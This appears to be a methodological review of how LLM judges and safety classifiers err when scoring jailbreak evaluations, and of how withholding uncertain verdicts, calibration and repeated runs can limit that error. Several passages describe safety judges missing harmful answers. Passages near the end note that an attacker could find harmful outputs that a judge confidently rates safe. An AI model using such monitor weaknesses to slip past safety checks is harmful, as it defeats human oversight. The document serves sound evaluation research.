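Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes this random variation from the effects of fixed choices such as the model and the scoring method. Suppose a judge's mistakes add 3 points to the unsafe rate, and reruns have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Averaging 25 runs reduces the random error to 0.14 points but doesn't change the 3-point error. If the error bar reflects only the reruns, it narrows as runs are added but stays centered about 3 points too high.

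Ayyagari's data show that changing the judge can affect results more than rerunning the same one. Of 15 comparisons in which one model was expected to beat another, 12 came out as expected in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge. Only 8 did so in every run with every judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the largest check of safety judges against human labels. It collected 6,642 labels for answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the judges scored between 51% and 59%.

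Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The coin flip in the title refers to accuracy, not to verdicts that change on a rerun. A classifier with frozen weights can be wrong on half of these answers and still have a flip rate of zero.

Agreement between judges also did not show that they were right. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. For each of the three judges mentioned above, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on answers that the other three judges had all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, accuracy would not have changed.

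These mistakes can reverse a comparison. In one case, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack (the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful), it had the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful answers the judge missed.

However, the accuracy figures come only from answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so they don't describe safety evaluations in general. People labelled 5,205 of these answers harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits these figures.) This selection left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy for any judge to classify, and kept many harmless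 answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) avoided this selection in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They applied eight evaluators to all 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under one attack, and the first author labelled every answer. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 answers, or 89%. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the first author labelled as successful attacks, so the evaluators disagreed on most of the answers that determine the attack success rate.

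Two of the evaluators pointed to opposite conclusions about which model was easier to attack:

| Evaluator | Attack success on Llama 2 | Attack success on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that humans had not labeled as successful attacks. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the mention of bombs appears to have triggered the flags.

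The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. Some of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of harm, since OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. A different definition is a weaker justification for flagging refusals because they mention a bomb. The same classifier would probably flag nearly all of those refusals again if it were rerun on the stored answers.

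## Withholding a verdict when the judge's confidence is low

An evaluation that reports some answers as "uncertain" can send them to a human reviewer or leave them unresolved. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) traces the idea of withholding verdicts to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 explored letting character-recognition systems decline to classify some characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for withholding and relates the error rate to the share of items withheld.

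### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a withheld verdict costs d, and a correct verdict costs nothing. If the more likely class has probability q, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Withholding is cheaper when 1 − q is greater than d, which gives the rule

withhold when q < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the evaluation withholds its verdict when the probability that an answer is unsafe lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With d = 0.5 or more, it never withholds a verdict, because choosing the more likely of the two classes is wrong at most half the time.

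This version treats both kinds of error alike, which safety testers may not want. Suppose instead that calling a dangerous answer safe costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and withholding costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the answer is unsafe, the expected costs are:

| Outcome | Expected cost | At p = 0.03 | At p = 0.30 | At p = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10p | **0.30** | 3.00 | 5.20 |
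| Unsafe | 1 − p | 0.97 | 0.70 | **0.48** |
| Withheld | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

"Safe" has the lowest expected loss when 10p is below 0.5, which means p is below 0.05. "Unsafe" has the lowest when p is above 0.5, and withholding a verdict has the lowest in between. The band for withholding therefore lies entirely below 0.5 rather than being centred on it. If the lock answer has a probability of 0.52, it still counts as unsafe. The main change is that the judge now withholds a verdict on an answer at 0.30, which a threshold of 0.5 would have passed as safe.

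A tester who assigned the same losses to errors but had to decide every item would set the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09, where 10p equals 1 − p. At that threshold, either verdict has an expected loss of about 0.91. If sending an item to a reviewer carries a larger loss than that, withholding a verdict is never worthwhile and there is no uncertain band.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Suppose 15% of the answers that a classifier scores at 0.03 are unsafe. Calling them safe then has an expected loss of 1.5 per answer rather than 0.3, and the evaluation should have withheld a verdict on them.

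### Coverage and error

To measure the effect of withholding verdicts, testers sort items by the judge's confidence, withhold the least confident verdicts first, and plot the error rate among the remaining verdicts against coverage, which is the share of items that receive a safe or unsafe verdict. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed this approach under the name "selective classification".

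Ndaoud and colleagues give an example in which low-risk items have scores around 0 and high-risk items have scores around 2, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so even the best possible classifier gets 15.9% of items wrong. Withholding the items near the midpoint can reduce the error rate among the rest to any level. With equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk items, the price is:

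| Error rate among verdicts given | Share of items withheld |
|---|---|
| 15.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 1% | 81% |

Ndaoud and colleagues argue that in many settings, withholding a verdict on a small share of items greatly improves accuracy. In their example, though, reaching the 5% target requires withholding almost half the items. The share a tester has to withhold depends on how well the scores separate the two classes.

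They also prove that, under an optimal rule, withholding more verdicts never raises the error rate. This isn't guaranteed for a real judge. If its confidence is no higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones, withholding its least confident verdicts reduces coverage without changing the error rate.

Testers can use labelled items to choose the two edges of the band. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the Python library MAPIE, does this with simulated judge scores for the task of deciding whether an answer contains invented facts. The program tries many pairs of edges on the labelled items. It keeps the pairs that meet three conditions with 90% confidence: at least 80% of "invented" verdicts are correct, at least 85% of "not invented" verdicts are correct, and no more than 20% of items are left without a verdict. Of these, it picks the pair that withholds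 the fewest verdicts.

The resulting band ran from 0.40 to 0.50, again not centred on 0.5. It withheld verdicts on 8% of new items, and 87% of the "invented" verdicts were correct. A simpler search that only required the targets to hold on the labelled items chose a single threshold of 0.40 and withheld no verdicts. It narrowly met the 80% target on new items, at 80.6%.

### Where a judge's confidence comes from

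If a prompted judge prints only a verdict, the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability the model assigned to the verdict word, such as "unsafe".

The probabilities a judge assigns to its verdict word are often missing or uninformative. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI* that many commercial models don't reveal them, and that they rise above 0.999 when the judge writes its output in a structured format. For three Qwen judges, confidence was higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, so withholding the least confident verdicts would have made the remaining ones less accurate. A judge that reasons first may have settled on its verdict before it writes the verdict word. A probability of 0.999 then shows only that the word follows from the reasoning, not that a second run would reason the same way.

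Qi and colleagues instead calculate confidence from the judge's reasoning, for example by checking whether the individual steps support the final verdict. This was a modest improvement on the same Qwen judges, with a correct verdict having higher confidence than a wrong one in 56–70% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Testers can also ask the judge to state its confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with word probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. Stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.12, against 0.27 for word probabilities, and the paper recommends using them to decide which comparisons need further attention. But answers with a stated 60–80% chance of winning won 46% of the time, less often than those with a stated 40–60% chance.

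The recommendation also rests on calibration, but calibration alone is not enough to decide which verdicts to withhold. The judge must also give wrong verdicts lower confidence than correct ones. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a verdict is right or wrong.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how well confidence is calibrated and how well it separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, for judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on the benchmark MT-Bench, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of word probabilities (0.096 against 0.185). But when a correct verdict was paired at random with a wrong one, the correct verdict had the higher stated confidence only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with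 74% for word probabilities. A tester who chose stated confidence for its better calibration would have withheld verdicts more or less at random.

The third source is agreement among simulated annotators, which Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) introduced in *Trust or Escalate*. They prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of one human annotator's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this method reduced the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 64% to 72%.

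On this dataset, most of that gain seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging, and may have nothing to do with simulating people. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the judge still ordered 70% of pairs correctly. The advantage did not carry over to the two smaller Qwen judges in *SCOPE*, where simulated annotators ordered fewer pairs correctly than plain word probabilities on all three benchmarks.

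Because these measures can give such different results, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which one they tested. Testers can also rerun the same judge with the same prompt and withhold a verdict when the results differ. This requires no confidence score.

### How well calibrated safety judges are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison for safety. Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The general models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were all overconfident, averaging 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

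Temperature scaling is an easy way to correct much of this overconfidence. It converts each probability into log-odds, divides by a single number T fitted on labelled items, and converts the result back. Hu's fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama 3.1 8B, where T was 9, a raw score of 0.01 becomes 0.38. Under the costs in the earlier example, the verdict changes from "safe" to "withheld".

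Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it can't make withholding more effective at a given coverage. Hu measured this by withholding the half of the items with the lowest confidence:

| Model | Calibration error before scaling | Error rate with every item decided | Error rate with half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
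| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Qwen and OLMo had almost the same calibration error, but withholding low-confidence verdicts cut Qwen's error rate by two-thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items, and many of its mistakes must have been among its more confident verdicts.

Word probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong for all six models, even though stated confidence was better calibrated. This matches the pattern in *SCOPE* and is a good reason to prefer word probabilities when a judge provides them. GPT-5.4 mini, one of Hu's reference models, does not provide them.

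The dedicated classifiers were better calibrated than the general models, with an average error of 0.13 against 0.205 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. A classifier may confidently label a harmful answer "safe" because its policy doesn't cover that harm.

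A score calibrated on a balanced benchmark also needs adjusting before testers use it elsewhere. Suppose only 5% of the answers in an evaluation are unsafe, and the safe and unsafe answers otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. The odds that an answer is unsafe are then 19 times lower than in the benchmark, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 5%, and a score of 0.05 to about 0.3%. A tester who kept the band from 0.05 to 0.5 would withhold verdicts on answers that, given the penalties above, the evaluation should call safe.

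### Judging with a guarantee

Testers can measure how often a judge's verdicts above a given confidence are wrong, instead of trusting the confidence itself. *Trust or Escalate* does this with a few hundred human-labelled items.

The procedure starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts differ from the human labels. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, to allow for chance in the sample. If people disagree with 20 of 200 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 10%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%. The procedure lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the tester's target.

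The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90% (or another level the tester picks), the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts on new items will be no higher than the target. Small targets require many labels. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs at least 59 accepted verdicts with no errors. The minimum is 299 for a 1% target and about 3,000 for a 0.1% target.

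To save money, the method can pass an item through several judges. Mistral 7B judges it first, GPT-3.5 takes over if Mistral's confidence is below its threshold, and GPT-4 Turbo judges it last, if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is below its threshold too, the method withholds the verdict.

On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 without withholding agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The table shows the coverage that *Trust or Escalate* reports for higher targets, first when the labelled items and the new items involved the same chatbots, and then when they involved different ones:

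| Target agreement with people | Coverage, same chatbots | Coverage, different chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% |

The method met its target in at least 90% of repeated trials, as guaranteed. Simply accepting GPT-4's verdicts when its confidence was at least 0.85 achieved 85% agreement in only 0.1% of trials.

The researchers also collected three to five extra human labels for some comparisons. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on withheld comparisons and 90.2% on accepted ones. The method tends to withhold comparisons that people disagree about more, but the difference is moderate, so withholding is a poor indicator that a comparison is ambiguous.

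*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that the framework assumes the judge's disagreement with people falls steadily as its confidence rises, an assumption that may not hold. If testers fix the list of thresholds in advance, a violation should mainly reduce coverage, because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails. If the judge were often wrong when most confident, the procedure would withhold almost every verdict.

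*SCOPE* deals with one cause of confident errors, a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. It runs each comparison in both orders and averages the probabilities. A judge that always picks the first answer with complete certainty averages 0.5, the least confident value possible, and the method withholds the verdict. Safety evaluations usually judge one answer at a time, so there is no order to reverse. But Hu found that swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" could turn a model that mostly raised false alarms into one that mostly missed harm, or the reverse. Averaging over both labellings might therefore help.

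*SCOPE* then accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted verdicts

on the labelled items, where α is the target error rate. With 500 accepted verdicts and a target of 10%, it allows 49 errors. This is less strict than the rule in *Trust or Escalate*, and so is the guarantee, which holds on average over possible sets of labelled items rather than with high probability for the set a tester actually has.

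With a target error rate of 10%, *SCOPE* kept average error rates just under 10% with every judge. Coverage on MT-Bench, the share of comparisons that received a verdict, ranged from 25% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 54% with Llama 3.1 70B. With a 5% target, coverage fell to 2% and 7% respectively. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers left out comparisons that people had labelled as ties.

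The same team went on to add web search in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), where judges check answers to factual questions. If a judge is uncertain, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It withholds the verdict only if the judge is still uncertain. At a 20% error target, the search step raised one judge's coverage on the Natural Questions benchmark from 7% to 82%. At a 5% target, coverage was between 3% and 21% even on TriviaQA, one of the easier benchmarks.

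Average error rates stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, tested model and benchmark. However, the proof applies only to a pair of confidence thresholds fixed in advance. The main experiments searched many pairs for the one with the highest coverage, so the selected pair's results may be partly due to luck. The researchers also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

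Web search supplies missing facts, but it can't settle an answer that is borderline because the rubric is unclear.

### What the guarantees leave out

All three methods limit the average rate of disagreement with reference labels on data similar to the labelled items. In an evaluation where 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe is 95% accurate. It would meet a 5% error target without withholding any verdicts, while missing every unsafe answer. It would also meet a requirement that 95% of "safe" verdicts be correct. Testers need a separate limit on the share of unsafe answers that the judge calls safe.

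The methods also do not guarantee the same verdict on a rerun. Two runs can both meet the error target and still disagree, because their errors may fall on different items. The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* assumes that the input alone determines the judge's verdict and its uncertainty, which is often untrue of judges that reason before giving a verdict. When the researchers repeated the web searches three months later, many of the results had changed. Error rates and coverage barely changed, but individual verdicts may have.

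The more serious problem is that a rule based on confidence can't catch confident errors. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that see evidence both for and against a claim and confidently pick a side, even though their instructions allow them to withhold a verdict. A judge could make a similar mistake on the lock answer by giving too much weight to its opening condemnation of burglary and calling the answer safe with a probability of 0.99. Passing an item to a second judge may not help either, because the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made many of the same mistakes as one another.

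Confidence scores can also mislead on unfamiliar material. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes items that a model can't confidently place in one class from items unlike anything in its training data. A low confidence score is meant to identify the first kind. A new jailbreak may be the second kind, and a classifier can give it a high-confidence score because it has learned nothing about such text.

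Safety evaluations often involve new attacks and new models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that safety classifiers were badly calibrated under attack and that their reliability varied with the model that wrote the answers. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the tested model or the judge requires recalibration. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* held when the chatbots changed, with some loss of coverage, but only ordinary conversations were tested, in which nobody was trying to fool the judge. An attacker who searches for harmful answers that the judge confidently rates as safe will produce data very unlike the labelled items. To keep the guarantee under such an attack, a tester needs human labels for the current model's answers to that attack, and new labels when the model or the attack changes.

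## Withholding a verdict when repeated runs disagree

Testers can also measure instability directly, without a confidence score. They run the judge or train the classifier several times and give a verdict only if a large enough majority of the runs agree. Choosing the size of that majority is hard, because even an item that is equally likely to get either verdict will sometimes produce a lopsided vote.

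### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, worked out a rule for retrained classifiers. It starts from the mode prediction, which is the label that a training procedure would give an item most often over all possible random seeds:

g(x) = the label y that maximises Pr(a newly trained model gives x the label y)

Computing this exactly would take unlimited trainings, but the majority of a small group of models usually matches it. The exceptions are items on which trainings split almost evenly, where one group's majority may be "safe" and the next group's "unsafe". A selective ensemble withholds its verdict on such items:

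1. Train n models with independent random seeds.
2. Count their votes on the item, and find the two most common labels.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin, tossed once for each of those votes, would split at least this unevenly in either direction (a two-sided binomial test).
4. If the answer is at most α, return the most common label. Otherwise, withhold the verdict.

At α = 0.05, five models can never produce a verdict, even if they are unanimous, because five coin tosses all match with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Six unanimous models can, because the probability falls to 0.031. With ten models, at least nine must agree, because the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9–1 is 0.021, while for 8–2 it is 0.109. With 20 models, at least 15 must agree, and the lock answer's 11–9 split is well short of that.

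The same test can be applied to reruns of a judge. How often it withholds a verdict depends on how the runs split and how many there are:

| Share of runs that give the more common verdict | Withheld with 10 runs | Withheld with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 96% |
| 60% | 95% | 87% |
| 75% | 76% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.4% | about 0% |

Ten runs are therefore too few for the test to detect even a clear majority reliably. If an item would be judged unsafe in 90% of runs, the test still withholds its verdict about a quarter of the time.

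Black and colleagues prove that, for any item, a selective ensemble returns a label other than the mode with probability at most α. With two labels, if the mode is "safe", each model returns "unsafe" at most half the time. The ensemble returns "unsafe" only when the majority for it is so large that a fair coin would rarely produce it, and the models produce such a majority no more often than the coin would. With ten models, the chance that the ensemble returns "unsafe" is at most 1.1%.

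That limit applies to all attempts, including those that end with no verdict, so the error rate among the verdicts given can be higher. Suppose 55% of runs call an item unsafe. A set of ten runs then gives the verdict "unsafe" 2.3% of the time, "safe" 0.45% of the time, and no verdict otherwise. About one in six of the item's verdicts is therefore "safe", even though most runs call it unsafe. This hardly matters in an evaluation made up mostly of clear items, but it matters to someone reading the verdict on a single close item.

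A second result covers two selective ensembles trained separately. If β is an upper limit on the share of items withheld, the two give different outputs on an average of at most

2(α + β)

of items. Here a withheld verdict counts as a disagreement. The proof assumes the worst case, in which each ensemble misses the mode on a share α of items and withholds a share β, with no overlap between any of these items.

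This bound is too loose to be much use. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, ensembles of ten withheld 4.3% of verdicts, which gives a bound of 18.6%. When Black and colleagues compared 24 single models on the same data, only 8.7% of items had any disagreement. Two single models therefore disagreed less often than the bound for two selective ensembles. The protection against direct reversals is much stronger. Even when single runs split evenly on an item, two sets of ten runs return opposite verdicts only about once in 4,300 pairs.

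### The seven datasets

The experiments covered credit, income, medicine and images of clothing. Black and colleagues trained 500 models for each of the five tabular datasets and 200 for each of the two image datasets, changing only the random seed. They grouped the models into ensembles and compared the ensembles' verdicts in pairs, with α = 0.05.

| Dataset | Items with any disagreement among single models | Withheld by ensembles of 10 | Withheld by ensembles of 20 |
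|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Colorectal histology | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

No pair of selective ensembles gave opposite verdicts on any test item, whether their models differed by random seed or by one training example. Ensembles of five achieved this only by withholding every verdict. The result is more impressive for the larger ensembles, which mostly withheld only 1–6% of verdicts, except on German Credit, a dataset of only 1,000 people. However, the experiment did not count it as a disagreement when one ensemble gave a verdict and another withheld it.

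The gain in consistency improved accuracy only slightly. On Adult, an ordinary majority vote of 20 models was right 84.2% of the time, while the selective version was right on 85.0% of the items it decided. The ordinary vote would have been right on only about half of the withheld items, so the test did identify items where the vote did about as well as chance. But about 92% of the errors were on items the selective version still decided, so they remained.

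### How large a majority is enough

Cooper and colleagues object that a verdict can match the most common one and still be arbitrary. If 51 of 101 models call an item unsafe, training two more could reverse the majority. Training thousands more might establish beyond doubt that "unsafe" is slightly more common, but a single model's verdict would still be little better than a coin toss.

The binomial test has this weakness because it becomes more lenient as the number of runs grows. With 1,000 runs, it needs a majority of only 532, so an item that 55% of runs call unsafe gets a verdict about 88% of the time. Cooper and colleagues instead require a minimum self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree on the item. In their experiments the minimum is 0.75. The two rules start out alike and then diverge:

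| Number of runs | Majority needed under the binomial test, α = 0.05 | Majority needed for self-consistency of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no majority is enough | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |

The better rule depends on what the tester wants to reproduce. The binomial test suits a team that will always repeat the full set of runs, while a fixed minimum suits an evaluation whose readers may check a verdict with a single run. A fixed minimum also gives "uncertain" a steadier meaning, because an item whose runs split 55–45 stays uncertain even after adding more runs.

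Cooper and colleagues measured how common such items are by training 101 models per dataset. One dataset was COMPAS, which covers 6,167 people and is used to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. With random forests (groups of decision trees), almost a quarter of its cases had a self-consistency of about 0.5, meaning the models split nearly evenly on them. About half had a self-consistency below 0.7.

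These figures come from models that were each trained on a fresh sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so some people appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The figures therefore don't measure how often verdicts flip when a model is retrained on identical data. Logistic regression gives identical verdicts when trained fully on identical data, but the rule withheld over a fifth of its verdicts here because the samples differed.

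Withholding reduced errors much more than in the selective-ensemble experiments, at a far higher price. The ranges cover the two racial groups in the data:

| Classifier | Error of single models | Withheld | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33% | 22–23% | 28–29% |
| Random forest | 36–37% | 54% | 23–24% |
| Decision tree | 38–39% | 62–64% | 22–24% |

To withhold fewer verdicts, Cooper and colleagues also replaced each of the 101 models with a majority vote of 51 models and applied the same rule to the 101 votes. For random forests, this cut the withheld share from 54% to 11%, but the error rate rose to 30–32%. If models vote independently, an item that splits single models 60–40 splits majorities of 51 models 93–7. The rule measures only the disagreement among the majorities, so the share of verdicts withheld depends on what counts as one run. A tester can lower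 that share without reducing the disagreement among the underlying models.

### Voting and averaging without withholding

A plain majority vote also reduces noise, and it gives every item a verdict. For an item that 90% of runs label unsafe, a majority vote over 11 runs (usually enough in Yagubyan's experiment) returns "safe" only 0.03% of the time, so withholding a verdict gains almost nothing. For an item that 55% of runs label unsafe, the same vote returns "safe" 37% of the time, and the reader can't tell from the result that the runs were closely split.

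*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on a task close to agent safety evaluation. Judges read a research report or a coding agent's record and decided whether it met one written requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions. Voting improved agreement with human labels, especially on the coding records, which averaged 49,000 tokens. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Further votes added little because the judge made most of the remaining errors consistently.

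If a judge or classifier produces scores, testers can average them instead of counting votes. Averaging preserves the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.99, which a vote would treat alike. Averaging may make little difference in practice. Cooper and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities before applying the threshold and saw no major change in their results. Like voting, averaging cannot settle an item that lies on the threshold.

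A majority vote can also override a useful dissent. *Cherry-pick Override* examined 27 cases in which a panel of three judges wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence. In 13 of them, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Requiring unanimity would have withheld those 13 verdicts, but not the other 14, where all three judges made the same mistake.

### Stopping early on clear items

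A developer can train ten classifiers once and then score any number of answers with little computation. Cooper and colleagues needed less than an hour for their common datasets, though fine-tuning ten language models would take far longer. A judge, by contrast, has to be rerun on every answer in every evaluation, so ten runs on 10,000 answers require 100,000 calls, most of them on plain refusals.

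A tester can save runs by stopping once the verdict looks clear, but repeating the binomial test after each run makes an unwarranted verdict more likely. On an evenly split item, one test after 20 runs gives a verdict 4% of the time. Testing after every run up to the twentieth gives one 11% of the time, because each test is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a verdict.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a method that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets all of it on "unsafe" before each run. An "unsafe" verdict multiplies the money by 1.8, and a "safe" verdict multiplies it by 0.2. If "unsafe" comes up at most half the time, the gambler does not gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore good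 evidence that "unsafe" is the more common verdict. A second gambler bets on "safe" in the same way.

With these stakes, six unanimous runs are enough to reach $20, since 1.8⁶ is 34. Suppose the tester withholds the verdict if neither gambler has reached $20 after 20 runs. An answer that 90% of runs call unsafe then takes about nine runs on average, and the tester withholds the verdict 6% of the time, compared with 26% for a fixed set of ten runs. If 95% of answers get the same verdict on every run and the rest use all 20 runs, the average is 6.7 runs per answer.

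*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports a much less promising result. Its certified rule cannot stop before 53 runs at the 0.05 level, even if they are unanimous, so it saved no runs within a budget of 20. The betting example suggests that the rule needs so many runs because of the particular inequality behind it, and that a judge with two verdicts can stop sooner.

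Close items need many runs under any method. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, with two possible answers, the number of runs needed to certify the majority grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two answers' shares, so halving the gap quadruples the minimum. Their rule stops early on clear questions and withholds an answer when the remaining budget looks too small. On school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer runs than a fixed eight per question and withheld an answer on 18.8% of questions. But the version they tested has no proven guarantee, because the certified version could not work within the budget of 16 runs.

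When a judge chooses among three labels, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, the most common label may have less than half the votes. *CITE* (2026) provides a sequential test for this case, which checks whether one label is more common than each of the others separately.

### When every run is wrong

Reruns of one judge tend to repeat the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of 419 pairs of answers. They sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and calculated the correlation between its errors across runs, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges.

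The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. At that accuracy, a correlation of 0.94–0.97 implies that two runs disagree on only about 1–3% of items. A rule that withholds verdicts when runs disagree would therefore keep nearly all of this judge's verdicts, although more than half are wrong.

Using different judges helps less than expected. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the majority verdict of five judges matched human votes no better than the best single judge did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 items from a medical benchmark that one judge had got wrong. Three other judges made the same mistake in 56% of their verdicts, compared with the 28% expected if errors were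 independent. The median of those three never beat the most accurate comparable judge, but the researchers chose that judge using the same data, which favours it.

Peng and colleagues found encouragingly little overlap between the errors of three leading judges, averaging only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Disagreement between such judges would reveal many errors that rerunning any one of them would miss. The benchmark's requirements were unusually precise, however, because Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous ones.

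### Whether the test carries over to a judge

None of these experiments applied the binomial test to a safety judge. The test requires only that the runs on an item are independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not need a retrained classifier. Runs can meet this condition and still share an error. If a judge has a 95% chance of calling a harmful answer safe, ten runs can be independent and nearly all wrong. The test then correctly identifies the judge's most common verdict, even though that verdict is wrong.

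The practical threats to independence are different for a judge. A developer controls the seeds of ten trainings, but a tester who uses a company's judge sees only its replies. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that a provider's caching may carry over from one run to the next. If the provider returns a stored reply ten times, the tester has only one independent verdict. Temperature zero can have the same effect. Yorke cites an earlier experiment in which judges run locally at this setting never varied. Ten identical verdicts from such a judge would pass the binomial test but would not be evidence that the item is clear.

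A provider may also update the judge partway through the runs, so they no longer come from one distribution. Running all the repeats close together reduces this risk but makes them more likely to share server conditions. Shared conditions should matter little for a judge that samples at a temperature well above zero, because sampling causes far more variation than rounding does.

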